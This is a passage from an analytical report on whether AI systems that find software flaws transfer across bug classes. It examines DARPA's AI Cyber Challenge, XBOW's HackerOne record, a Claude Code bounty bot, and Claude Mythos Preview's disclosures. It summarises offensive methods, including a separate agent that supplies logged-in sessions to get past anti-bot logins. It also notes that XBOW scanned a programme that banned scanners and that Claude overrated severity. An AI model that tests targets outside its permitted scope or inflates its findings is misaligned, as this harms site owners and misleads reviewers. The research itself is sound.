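| Resource exhaustion | At least 8, in PDFBox and POI | A file makes the program loop, run extremely slowly or use up its memory |

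At least two other Java flaws were backdoors, hidden code that the organizers wrote to misbehave when given the right input. Finding one shows that a system can read unusual code and work out what would trigger it, but ordinary libraries rarely contain such code.

Path traversal, XXE, server-side request forgery and command injection all follow the injection pattern described earlier. Success on them is fairly good evidence that a system can recognize this pattern in source code and build an input that exploits it. Testing a web application with access to its source code requires the same skill. The contest did not cover the extra work of testing a live website without its source code.

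At least a third of the Java flaws are resource exhaustion, which is much less relevant to web and logic flaws. A system can recognize success without knowing what the program is for, because the program only has to run for too long or use too much memory.

The real flaws that the systems found in Java were even further from web security. Most were stack overflows or memory exhaustion. A stack overflow in Java usually means that a function keeps calling itself until it runs out of space, which crashes the program but doesn't let an attacker overwrite memory. Java reports both kinds of error without a special hook. Carney's slides show that the systems found no real Java flaws in the semifinal and 12 in the final, with Theori finding the most. The systems improved at finding bugs in Java, but these results are little evidence that they can find injection flaws that nobody planted. Such flaws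 may have been rare, since OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these projects through similar harnesses.

The list of planted flaws contains no authentication or authorization class. The contest had no natural way to include one, because the input to a harness comes with no user, password or record of who owns what. An organizer could have written a harness that made the program crash whenever one customer received another's invoice, but that would have given the systems the rule they needed to infer. The same applies to a logic flaw such as a discount code that works twice. A system that found a real flaw of either kind could not have scored with it unless the flaw also caused a crash.

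One of the Java projects was HertzBeat, a monitoring system that people log in to and use through a web interface, so the choice of software did not rule out testing for access-control flaws. HertzBeat had 78,000 lines of code, a single harness and no planted flaws. A competing system could have earned points by crashing it through that harness, but not by showing that one user could read another user's data.

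## Web bug bounties: what XBOW's HackerOne record shows

A company with a bug bounty might well pay for an access-control flaw, which earned nothing by itself in DARPA's contest. The company publishes rules on which websites and applications outsiders may test and which flaws it will accept. A bug hunter sends in a report with evidence, and the company decides whether the flaw is real and how much to pay for it. Some organizations instead run vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs), which accept reports but usually pay nothing.

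XBOW's agent submitted about 1,060 reports through HackerOne and reached first place in the platform's US ranking in the second quarter of 2025. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, reports that it then finished first worldwide for the same quarter. Whether the ranking measures general skill at finding web flaws depends on what HackerOne gives points for and which kinds of flaw the agent reported.

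### What the ranking rewards

HackerOne ranks bug hunters by reputation points. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report earns 7 points once the company has accepted it ("triaged") or fixed the flaw ("resolved"). A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. A duplicate of someone else's report can earn 2 points. An "informative" report, which the company closes without acting on, doesn't change the score. A hunter loses 5 points for a "not applicable" report unless they withdraw it.

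These rules favour volume. A report that wins the largest bounty bonus earns 57 points, and eight accepted reports with no bounty earn 56. Companies accepted or fixed 433 of XBOW's reports, which at 7 points each would come to 3,031 points before any bounties. A specialist would need about 53 reports with the largest bonus to match that. XBOW's true figure may be lower, because HackerOne gives no reputation for reports to one type of VDP. Mistakes also lose few points. XBOW's 209 informative reports would have lost it none, and its own staff withdrew most of the 36 that ended as not applicable.

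### The campaign

XBOW first worked out what it was allowed to attack. It used language models and some manual work to turn the programmes' written rules into a list of permitted domains, then added their subdomains. The process was imperfect, and one programme removed XBOW because automatic scanners were not allowed.

XBOW then had to choose among the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in HackerOne's programmes. These were too many for a start-up to attack, even though XBOW says it focused on specific vulnerability classes. It therefore scored each site on signals such as its technologies, its login forms, the number of addresses the agent could reach and whether a firewall protected it. Large companies often have many near-identical copies of a site, so XBOW also compared sites' text and screenshots to group the copies together.

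The agent then attacked the chosen sites without access to their source code, and XBOW's validators checked its findings. XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

XBOW's description of the agent as needing no human input may be true of the attacks themselves, but people helped interpret the rules, designed the scoring system and reviewed the results. The success rate of the submitted reports therefore reflects the work of both the agent and the reviewers, and XBOW does not say how many findings the reviewers rejected.

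### How many reports were genuine

XBOW published the outcomes in June 2025, while many reports were still open.

| Status | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The company fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The company acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it |
| Duplicate | 208 | The company already knew of the flaw, or one fix covered several reports |
| Informative | 209 | The company closed the report without acting on it |
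| Not applicable | 36 | The report did not show a valid, reproducible problem |
| New | 33 | Nobody had assessed the report yet |
| Pending | 125 | The company's review was unfinished |

The counts add up to 1,044, about 16 short of the "nearly 1,060" reports. XBOW writes on the same page that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a different total, 285 vulnerabilities, and does not explain it.

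The success rate depends heavily on which reports one counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, among all reports | 130 / 1,060 | 12% |
| Fixed or acknowledged, among all reports | 433 / 1,060 | 41% |
| Fixed or acknowledged, among assessed reports | 433 / 886 | 49% |
| The same, leaving out duplicates entirely | 433 / 678 | 64% |
| Fixed, acknowledged or duplicate, among assessed reports | 641 / 886 | 72% |

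Lbath and colleagues give both the lowest and the highest of these figures. They write that programmes judged 72% of 886 closed reports genuine, and elsewhere that 12% of all 1,060 reports were fixed. The 72% figure holds only if every duplicate counts as genuine and every triaged report as closed.

Most duplicates presumably describe real flaws that someone else reported first, so counting them as genuine is a reasonable, if slightly generous, way to measure whether the agent can recognize a flaw. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a company can mark several reports as duplicates when one fix resolves them all, so some of the 208 may repeat other reports by XBOW. HackerOne's reputation rules also cover duplicates of reports that were not applicable, so a duplicate need not describe a real flaw. If one accepts the companies' judgement, the share of genuine reports is therefore between 49%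 and 72%.

The rate could be much higher under a technical definition of "genuine". XBOW says that many of its informative reports went to programmes that exclude flaws in other companies' products, or classes such as cache poisoning, in which an attacker makes a site store a harmful page and serve it to other visitors. The rate would be 96% if all 209 informative reports described real flaws, but nobody outside XBOW and the companies can tell how many did.

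The 12% figure reflects how quickly companies fix flaws more than it reflects the agent's performance. XBOW had submitted most of the reports within the previous 90 days. HackerOne (2026) reports that the average time to resolve a flaw fell from 135 days to 62 over two years, while the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%. Many flaws from XBOW's campaign would still have been unfixed in June 2025, however good the reports were.

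XBOW's severity figures also need care. XBOW says that programme owners rated the previous 90 days' submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, a total of 885. But only 641 reports in the whole campaign were resolved, triaged or duplicates, so companies must have closed at least 244 of the rated reports for other reasons or not finished assessing them.

All of these totals come from XBOW, although companies made the individual decisions. Lbath and colleagues date the first fully autonomous agents to June 2025 because of this campaign. The date moves to August when they exclude results that rest only on a developer's own report.

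### What kinds of flaw the agents found

XBOW names nine types of flaw that it found but gives no count for any of them. HackerOne has published one figure for all the autonomous agents on its platform. According to Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, the agents submitted more than 1,100 reports in the period covered, nearly half were valid, and 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting (XSS). HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) gives the number of valid reports of each type from everyone on the platform between July 2024 and June 2025, about 84,900 in all. The table shows these figures, with a dash where there is none.

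| Type of flaw | Did XBOW name it? | Share of agents' valid reports | Share of all valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Yes | 78% | 15.5% |
| SQL injection, path traversal, XML external entities, remote code execution | Yes | – | – |
| Server-side request forgery | Yes | – | – |
| Information disclosure, exposed secrets | Yes | – | 9.4% (disclosure only) |
| Cache poisoning | Yes | – | – |
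| Authorization (improper access control and IDOR) | No | – | 17.4% |
| Authentication | No | – | 2.0% |
| Business logic | No | – | – |

XBOW's list doesn't mention authentication, authorization or logic flaws. It ends with "and more", so XBOW may have found some, but the omission suggests that they were not a prominent part of the campaign. On HackerOne as a whole, authorization flaws were slightly more common than XSS. Valid reports of IDOR, a type of authorization flaw, rose by 29% in a year, while valid XSS reports fell by 14%.

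The figure for all agents also gives a rough estimate of XBOW's share of XSS. HackerOne (2025) counts more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents. If 78% of 560 were XSS, about 123 were something else. Suppose all 433 of XBOW's resolved and triaged reports are among the 560. Even if XBOW found all 123 of the other flaws, the remaining 310 of its reports (about 72%) would be XSS. HackerOne's count comes from a five-month review that may not cover exactly the same reports. But XBOW probably submitted most of the agents' reports, so its share of XSS can't have been very different from the overall share.

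Counting reports may also exaggerate the number of separate flaws. One of XBOW's best-known findings, an XSS flaw in Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect VPN product, affected more than 2,000 hosts belonging to many organizations. XBOW does not say how many of its reports concerned this flaw.

### Why so much cross-site scripting

Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged on Hacker News that the campaign had produced many XSS reports, and said the main reason was that XSS is "a really common vulnerability". The site frontpage has a copy of the discussion.

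This could be part of the explanation but not all of it, since XSS's share of valid reports was about five times as large for the agents as for everyone. The platform's figures show what people chose to report, and people have a financial reason to look for other flaws. Dividing HackerOne's total rewards by its valid reports gives about $630 per XSS report, $1,270 per IDOR and $1,350 per authentication flaw. Human hunters may leave many XSS flaws unreported, and an agent that can search thousands of sites cheaply could find and report them.

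HackerOne's explanation is closer to a lack of skill. It says that agents are good at matching patterns and finding surface-level flaws, much like traditional scanners, and that IDORs and business logic flaws still require people who understand the system. In its survey of researchers, 58% named business logic as a weak point of AI tools. But these are opinions from 2025, and an agent's results depend on more than skill. The expected number of accepted reports in a bug class is roughly

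flaws within reach × share the agent finds × share that survive checking.

Suppose a group of websites contains 1,000 XSS flaws and 1,000 authorization flaws, and an agent finds 40% of the flaws it can reach in each class. If all the XSS flaws are on public pages and 90% of the findings survive checking, the agent gets 360 accepted XSS reports. If 900 of the authorization flaws are behind a login the agent doesn't have, and only half of the findings survive because the oracle is weaker, it gets 20 accepted authorization reports. XSS would then make up 95% of its accepted reports, even though the agent is equally good at finding both kinds of flaw when it can reach them.

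XBOW's checking clearly favoured XSS over IDORs, because its browser check could confirm XSS. In its current documentation, XBOW still lists IDOR as a "public preview", a label it gives to only four types of flaw. XBOW also classes improper authentication (CWE-287) and missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306) as informational, meaning the agent doesn't try to exploit them. If XBOW's product still has these limits, its 2025 agent probably had them too.

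The choice of targets may have had a similar effect. XBOW attacked a very large number of sites, and creating accounts on all of them would have been a lot of work. In its write-up of the campaign, XBOW does not say how often the agent was logged in. XBOW also focused on specific bug classes, so the mix of bugs it found partly reflects what it chose to look for before the search began.

Some evidence suggests that the agent could do more than the mix indicates. Dolan-Gavitt mentions that it found an authentication bypass in Scoold, an open-source question-and-answer site, when it had access to the source code. XBOW (2026) reports that the agent broke an encrypted cookie in a benchmark in 17.5 minutes by using differences in the server's error messages. A lack of skill is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the shortage of other flaws, but two successes don't show how much it contributed.

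### The critics' case

Several people in the Hacker News discussion argued that first place meant less than it seemed. One said that success in bug bounties depends largely on volume, because there are countless programmes and most pay too little to attract leading researchers. Another, a co-founder of a company that does mostly manual testing, said that nobody can make a living from unpaid programmes, so many easy flaws remain in them. On this view, the agent came first partly because few skilled people were looking for the same flaws.

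XBOW's own figures support part of this argument. It says that most of its 303 triaged reports came from VDPs, which are unpaid. That is at least 152 reports, or 35% of the 433 accepted. The real share could be much higher, because XBOW doesn't say how many of the resolved reports came from paid programmes. It also hasn't published its earnings or computing costs.

XBOW's results also varied widely between programmes. One commenter found that 22 of its 24 closed reports to Walt Disney were valid (92%), compared with 3 of 43 to AT&T (7%). Others in the discussion said that Disney paid no bounties, while AT&T paid up to $5,000 and excluded more kinds of flaw. Two programmes are too few to separate the effects of competition for bounties and programme rules, but the gap suggests that an agent's overall success rate depends greatly on where it sends its reports.

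Dolan-Gavitt replied that every reported vulnerability was real and came with executable proof, and that many were critical. He attributed the rejections largely to company policies and to other researchers reporting the same flaw first. This reasonably answers the charge that XBOW flooded companies with invented bugs, but not the point about competition, since easy flaws in neglected programmes are also real. It also doesn't establish how accurate the agent was by itself. Another commenter asked how many findings XBOW's staff had to review to obtain about 1,000 valid submissions, but nobody in the thread gave a number.

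XBOW's Waisman has since written that the leaderboard was never the goal in itself, but also that first place "proved that an AI can indeed perform at the highest level of security research". The second claim goes too far, because a handful of routine reports can raise a hunter's rank as much as one brilliant report. XBOW had also thought its rise surprising because, unlike established hunters, it had no earlier reports that could earn points during the quarter. That makes the number of reports more impressive, but doesn't show how difficult the bugs were to find.

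In the same August 2025 statement, XBOW said it would stop trying to climb the leaderboard and focus on testing customers' software before release. Waisman says that the agent frees human testers "to explore frontier vulnerability classes and the application-specific bugs that matter most". He doesn't list these bugs, but they probably include authorization and logic flaws. XBOW did not present its success on HackerOne as evidence that its agent had mastered such flaws.

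### A later agent that could stay logged in

The AI bounty hunter whose false positives tl;dr sec described provides a contrast. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026), both experienced bug hunters, explain how they built it around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They used it in the first half of 2026 on targets that included HackerOne and Google's bounty programme. Each had already written instructions for his own speciality. JD's covered flaws in the code that runs in a visitor's browser, and Thacker's included finding overlooked sites and testing for IDORs.

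The first version, which only combined these instructions, typically spent about twenty minutes on a target and then stopped at the first plausible explanation for what it saw. Thacker and JD made it turn each finding into further tasks, which kept it searching for hours, sometimes on sites with almost nothing to find. They then added a supervising agent that moved it off unpromising sites and told it to keep searching the others.

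The bot was still finding mostly duplicates and minor issues, which its builders blamed on its inability to stay logged in. Websites' defences against automated logins stopped it so often that at one point it was using 80% of its tokens (the units of text a model processes) trying to log in. Thacker and JD solved this by having a separate agent log in from an ordinary physical computer and supply the other agents with logged-in sessions. They say that serious findings, including IDORs and other authorization flaws, then "started pouring in", and that staying logged in improved the findings more than any better model or set of instructions did.

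This is the best available evidence that access to accounts, rather than understanding of authorization, can limit a web agent. It is not a controlled experiment, because Thacker and JD changed other parts of the system over the same months. They also do not give before-and-after counts for each bug class. Some serious access-control flaws require no account. One of the four findings they describe at length was that a Western Union service returned customers' personal details to anyone who sent it a phone number.

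One of the other three was XSS in a cryptocurrency trading site. The remaining two were in a portal Google uses to manage its partners. The first let an administrator at a partner company give another account Google's highest level of access. In the second, the server's response to a wrong one-time password included a scrambled copy of the right one, which an attacker could recover. So three of the four are authentication or authorization flaws, which XBOW did not name in its 2025 campaign. The builders chose these four bugs as showpieces, so they are not a representative sample, and the builders credit the work jointly to Claude Code and themselves.

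The bot's 126 reported findings were also more severe than XBOW's. Thacker and JD list 88 of them (70%) as high or critical, compared with 296 of XBOW's 885 rated submissions (33%). They describe 112 (89%) as confirmed real, counting 35 duplicates and 77 that were accepted or still under review. The true rate may be lower, since the reports still under review haven't been confirmed.

PentesterLab (2026) concludes from the project that the model matters but that most of the work lies in logging in, choosing targets, persistence and validation. So the bot's success on authorization flaws can't simply be credited to a general ability that it also used on XSS, because a person had written instructions for IDOR testing and two people had spent months removing the obstacles to using them.

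Other published figures from 2026 show that AI use is spreading. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that about 66% of submissions to its bounty for WordPress software involved AI, up from 16% when it began tracking in late November 2025. Researchers reported their own AI use, and the figure includes those who used it for only part of their work. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that reports across HackerOne rose by 76% in a year while the share that were valid held steady. Neither source breaks down AI-assisted reports by bug class, so HackerOne's 78% for XSS in 2025 remains the clearest figure for autonomous agents.

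### What a bounty record leaves out

Unlike the AI Cyber Challenge, bounties tested XBOW's agent on live targets with firewalls, old software and unusual configurations. Nobody had prepared a harness, and developers had made the flaws by accident. A company that must fix a flaw, and perhaps pay for it, has good reason to reject a weak report. XBOW's accepted reports therefore show that its agent could find several kinds of injection flaw, and server-side request forgery, in real services without seeing the code. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had found path traversal, XML external entities and request forgery in Java libraries, so AI systems have now found these types in both settings. But they were different systems, so this doesn't show that XBOW's agent would have succeeded in the contest, or that the contest's systems would have succeeded on live services.

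Unlike in the contest, nobody knows how many flaws XBOW's agent missed, or how many of those were authorization flaws. Nobody can see its failed attempts either. Dolan-Gavitt presents unlimited attempts as a strength of using validators. That helps an agent find bugs, but 100 accepted XSS reports could have come from 200 attempts or 200,000.

A test that PentesterLab describes shows how a bounty record can omit an agent's failures. Eddie Zhang ran several AI systems on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses that had an unpublished flaw. One of them, the open-source hacking agent Strix, worked for almost 12 hours, used 60 million tokens and missed the flaw. A model running on local hardware found it every time, with a simple scaffold that made it read the code file by file. Because Zhang knew about the flaw, he could count the Strix run as a failure. In a bounty programme,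 the same run would have produced no report and left the agent's success rate unchanged.

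## Tests of one model on several kinds of flaw

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so it shows a model's failures as well as its successes, unlike a bug-bounty record. One model's scores on memory bugs and web flaws are still hard to compare, even though they seem to be direct evidence about transfer.

### What two benchmark scores can't show

CyberGym consists mostly of memory bugs that fuzzers found in open-source C and C++ projects. The agent receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. CVE-Bench uses web applications with published, critical flaws. The agent attacks a running copy and succeeds if it reaches a set goal, such as logging in as an administrator. XBOW's benchmark uses web applications written for the test, and the agent must retrieve a secret string from each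 one. BountyBench uses a mix of real systems in which people had earned bug bounties, and sets separate tasks for finding, exploiting and repairing the flaws.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of memory bugs and 40% on a set of web flaws. The web tasks may simply be harder. A formula from educational testing makes this precise. If θ is the model's skill at a bug class and *b* is the difficulty of the set, the chance of solving a typical task is

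1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

A model with θ = 0 for both classes would score 60% on a set with *b* = −0.41 and 40% on a set with *b* = 0.41. Converting the two scores back into the formula's units gives a gap of 0.81, and this gap equals

(θ for memory − θ for web) + (*b* for web − *b* for memory).

The two scores give only the sum. The gap could be all skill, all difficulty or any mixture of the two.

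Testing a second model on the same tasks helps a little. Suppose it scores 50% on memory bugs and 45% on web flaws, a gap of only 0.20. Subtracting this gap from the first model's cancels the difficulty terms and shows that the first model is stronger on memory bugs, relative to web flaws, than the second. But the size of either model's skill gap remains unknown.

The rules of the test also affect scores. If the memory benchmark allows two attempts at each task and the web benchmark allows one, a score of 60% on the memory benchmark corresponds to only about 37% per attempt, assuming that the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent. The memory score, which looked higher, is then slightly lower than the web score. Hints can have an even larger effect. A valid login token raised one agent's success on SQL injection flaws from 8% to 67%. A published flaw and its fix may also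 have been in a model's training data.

Such differences are common. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents published between January 2023 and March 2026 and found that the papers' evaluation methods were often too different to compare.

A mixed set such as BountyBench avoids some of these problems, because the same scaffold and rules can cover every task. But the tasks for different bug classes aren't necessarily equally difficult, and dividing one set into classes leaves few tasks in each. If a model solves 6 of 10 authorization tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to tell whether the model is poor or very good at finding authorization flaws.

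### One model at the top of several tests

Claude Mythos Preview has been tested on several types of software. The table combines a comparison reported by Lbath and colleagues with results from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme that gives about 50 partner organizations access to the model. Rankings are easier to interpret than scores, because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score.

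| Test | Target | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of browser-engine vulnerabilities | The code in browsers that displays and runs web pages | Complete exploits in 14% of attempts |
| XBOW's web exploit benchmark | Web applications | A "significant step up over all existing models", according to XBOW |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Exploit development in general | The strongest performer on both |
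| Two cyber ranges run by the UK's AI Security Institute | Simulated multi-step attacks | The first model to complete both |

XBOW's result is the most relevant to transfer because Mythos Preview, which had already found many memory bugs in operating systems and browsers, also led on a benchmark of web flaws. This supports the prediction claim, at least for the top-ranked model, but it gives little evidence about whether the second-best model for memory bugs is also second-best for web flaws. Anthropic chose which of its testers' comments to quote, and it doesn't give XBOW's scores or say which kinds of web flaw the model exploited.

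The result is weaker evidence for the causal claim, because Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors at many things.

The same problem affects long-term trends. Lbath and colleagues collected 104 record scores since 2024 on twelve security benchmarks and found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached the scores of closed models about 7.6 months later (95% interval 5.4 to 10.0). Their calculation sensibly gives each benchmark its own starting level to allow for differences in difficulty. But it assumes that scores on all twelve rise at the same rate, so it can't show whether web scores rise more slowly than memory scores. It also uses only record scores, which leaves out any model that did very well on one benchmark and badly on another.

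Summary figures from governments have a similar limitation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, about four months behind the leading US models in cyber capability. On the browser-engine benchmark, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview's rate was 14%, and the difference could be due to chance. Two models that perform equally well on browser exploits can still differ on authorization flaws, and a single estimate of the delay would not show that difference.

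The cyber ranges test more than bug finding. An attacker on a range has to get through a series of computers, and may use software flaws, stolen passwords and careless settings to do so. Completing a range shows that a model can combine these steps, but not which bug classes it would find in unfamiliar code. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the AI Security Institute's tests did not show that Mythos Preview could reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. The institute concluded that the model can exploit systems with weak security, and said it would track how AI-enabled vulnerability discovery performs on real systems.

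There is some evidence that benchmarks help predict performance on real software. For a few models that nobody had yet shown to work at a given level of autonomy on real software, Lbath and colleagues inferred the level partly from benchmark scores. They did this only when the model matched a proven one on several independent measures, a suitable scaffold was available, and other sources supported the match. Direct evidence has confirmed or preceded seven of the eight inferences, and the eighth is untested. This is encouraging, although any inference made after the direct evidence was not a real forecast. The inferences also concern transfer from one model to another on the same task, such as discovery or patching, rather than from memory bugs to authorization flaws.

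### What Claude found in open-source software

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. According to Help Net Security, the company also described the model as exceptionally good at finding flaws in web applications and cryptography libraries. Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was withholding the details.

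By 2 November 2026, enough details were public to examine the bug classes. Anthropic lists the public CVE records and GitHub security advisories for flaws that its models found. Merging duplicate entries leaves 98 findings, which the table sorts using Anthropic's labels and short descriptions.

| Bug class | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety | 67 | Buffer overflows in FreeRDP, LibreOffice and Wireshark |
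| Injection | 10 | SQL injection in Ghost, path traversal in Joomla |
| Cryptographic | 9 | Forged certificates and signatures in wolfSSL |
| Authentication | 4 | Login bypasses in Rocket.Chat and FreeRDP |
| Authorization | 2 | Access across repositories in Gitea and across namespaces in Temporal |
| Resource exhaustion | 3 | An endless loop in dnsmasq |
| Other | 3 | Server-side request forgery in Mastodon, a sandbox bypass in Twig |

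The memory-safety row includes two integer errors in file-unpacking code and one stack overflow that Anthropic labels "other". None of the 98 findings is labeled as business logic.

These findings all come from one company's programme and cover every main class in the report's grid except logic flaws, so they are good evidence for breadth. But the list combines findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models without identifying which model found each flaw, so it isn't quite a test of one system. The 98 findings are also only about 2% of the 5,087 that Anthropic had disclosed to developers. Anthropic reveals a finding's class only when its disclosure window closes, so the rest could have a different mix of classes.

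The mix of bug classes in the table depends heavily on the software, which may explain why Claude appears much better at memory bugs than at anything else. None of the fifteen findings in web applications, or in the services and libraries that developers use with them, is a memory bug. Seven are injection flaws and five are authentication or authorization flaws. The other three are a request forgery flaw and a failure to verify signatures, both in Mastodon, and the sandbox bypass in Twig.

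Authentication and authorization flaws make up 5 of the 15 findings in web software, or a third, compared with about 19% of all valid reports on HackerOne in the year to June 2025. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for 5 out of 15 is about 12% to 62%. Still, Claude doesn't seem to avoid these classes in software where they are common. Claude also had the source code, which XBOW's agent mostly lacked in its bug-bounty campaign.

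The best comparison within one program comes from wolfSSL, a cryptography library written in C. Twelve of the 98 findings are in wolfSSL. Claude's models found five memory bugs and seven cryptographic flaws, such as accepting a message without checking the authentication code that proves nobody has altered it. The software type, language and development team are the same for both classes. But nobody knows how many flaws of each class remain, so the counts don't show that the models were equally good at finding both.

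#### How reviewers could confirm them

A cryptographic flaw doesn't usually cause a crash, so AddressSanitizer can't confirm it, but there is often another oracle that is nearly as good. If a reviewer suspects that a library accepts forged signatures, they can give it one and see whether it does. A library must reject forgeries whatever application uses it, and published standards describe this rule in detail. For one of the wolfSSL flaws, CVE-2026-5194, Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

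Cryptographic flaws therefore show that Claude's success extends beyond bugs that cause crashes. They are weaker evidence about flaws like the invoice example, which break a rule specific to the application.

The published authorization flaws are closer to that example, but the rules they break are still fairly visible. Gitea hosts code in separate repositories, and a key for one repository gave access to data in another. Temporal runs automated workflows in separate namespaces, and a user of one namespace could change or delete workflows in another. In both cases the program's structure suggests where the boundary should be. It would be harder to discover that a company's accountants may read every invoice but its sales staff may not.

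One of the Rocket.Chat flaws lets anyone delete files without logging in. A reviewer could confirm it by creating a file, sending the request without logging in and checking whether the file is gone. A secret marker would not confirm this flaw. The class of a flaw doesn't completely determine how hard it is to check, and some authentication flaws are almost as simple to check as a crash.

Anthropic's usual process for confirming findings is the same for all bug classes. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the issue, judges whether it is real, assesses its severity and writes a report. Sometimes Anthropic sends findings to developers without this check, including when the developers ask for that. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the candidates that enter the process are "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis". A crash is evidence that something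 went wrong, whereas a hypothesis may come with no evidence, so their success rates probably differ.

#### Does the confirmation rate differ by class?

The best-known confirmation rate for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's May update, in which reviewers confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings (90.6%) as real. Independent firms assessed most of the findings, and Anthropic assessed a small number itself. The model had rated all 1,752 as high or critical severity, but reviewers agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were that severe.

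Anthropic does not publish the share of findings that reviewers confirmed in each bug class, but a rough calculation gives a minimum. If the 1,587 confirmed findings had the same mix of classes as the 98 public ones, about 500 would be something other than memory bugs. Even if all 165 rejected findings were also non-memory flaws, reviewers would have confirmed about 75% of the non-memory findings. For authentication and authorization flaws alone, the same calculation gives about 97 confirmed findings, so the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to nearly 100%. These limits are approximate because the public list includes findings of lower severity and from other models.

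wolfSSL offers a narrower clue. In their discussion of whether LLM-written reports are valid, Lbath and colleagues give a confirmed share of 97% for the library. If the seven cryptographic flaws among its twelve public findings are typical, the rate for cryptographic flaws must also be high. The rejected 3% could not lower it much, even if they were all cryptographic. This is one project, though, and it may have been an unusually good one for Claude.

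Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned the overall rate of 91.4% that Anthropic was reporting about five months after the programme began. He counted 245 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger but only 202 fixed ones. He also recalled the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl. Mythos reported five findings in curl, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

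The number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rate is wrong. Anthropic can withdraw a finding because it was mistaken, because somebody already knew about the flaw, or because an edit created a new ledger entry. Unfixed findings may also be real, since developers need time to fix them. The curl result is more direct evidence that accuracy can be poor, even in C software, where Claude has found most of its public flaws. However, five findings are too few to estimate a rate.

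Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also compared severity ratings. Among findings rated by both Claude and the developers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3% that way. Claude agreed much better with the outside firms, giving the same rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Anthropic explains that developers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see while working. The same lack of knowledge of the project makes authorization and logic flaws hard to judge. But the two comparisons cover different findings, so this lack of knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

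### High confirmation rates on other software

Mythos Preview's partners have used it on many other types of software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered its false positive rate better than human testers'. These results support transfer between software types. Anthropic's account doesn't break down either total by bug class. Each partner also knew its own code and could have given the model help that an outsider could not.

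Other systems have reached similar or higher confirmation rates. The table uses the figures that Lbath and colleagues collected.

| System | Software | Date of evidence | Share confirmed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android system | Android apps | August 2025 | 97% of reported flaws | The developers' report, with checkable details |
| Aikido Attack | Applications under security testing | May 2026 | 96% | An outside security firm |
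| DeepSeek V4 Pro with a published scaffold | A production code base | October 2026 | 94.5% | A research paper, with checkable details |
| RepoAudit | Whole code repositories | May 2025 | 94% | Developers confirmed or fixed the bugs |
| Mythos Preview | Open-source projects | May 2026 | 90.6% | Mostly outside security firms |

The security firm Doyensec assessed Aikido Attack, a commercial agent that anyone can sign up for, in a comparison with XBOW. Aikido Attack's 96% accuracy is stronger evidence than the Android system's 97% because an outside firm checked it. The two results show that high accuracy isn't confined to C libraries, which weakens the argument that AI systems are only reliable when a sanitizer can check their work.

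But these rates measure precision, which leaves out the flaws a system missed, so similar rates don't show that the systems are equally good at finding flaws in each type of software. Suppose a collection of apps contains 100 injection flaws and 100 authorization flaws. A system that correctly reports 60 of the injection flaws and 3 of the authorization flaws, with no false reports, has a precision of 100% in both classes, even though it missed 40 of the injection flaws and 97 of the authorization flaws.

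A developer can also choose how certain a system must be before it reports a flaw. With a high threshold, a system can reach 97% on almost any software by not reporting difficult cases. This helps the person reading the reports, but it makes the rates in the table a poor basis for ranking skill across software types. The systems also use different models and scaffolds, so the rates don't show whether any one system's skill transfers.

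### Growth in every class of public record

If AI systems find many kinds of flaw, their effect should eventually appear in public records. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, about 2.3 times as many. The monthly number nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records increased in every class of vulnerability.

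The number of recorded bugs grew in every class, as one would expect if AI skill transferred widely, but several other explanations also fit. If memory bugs had surged while authorization flaws stayed level, the records would have been evidence against transfer, or at least evidence that something prevented people from using it.

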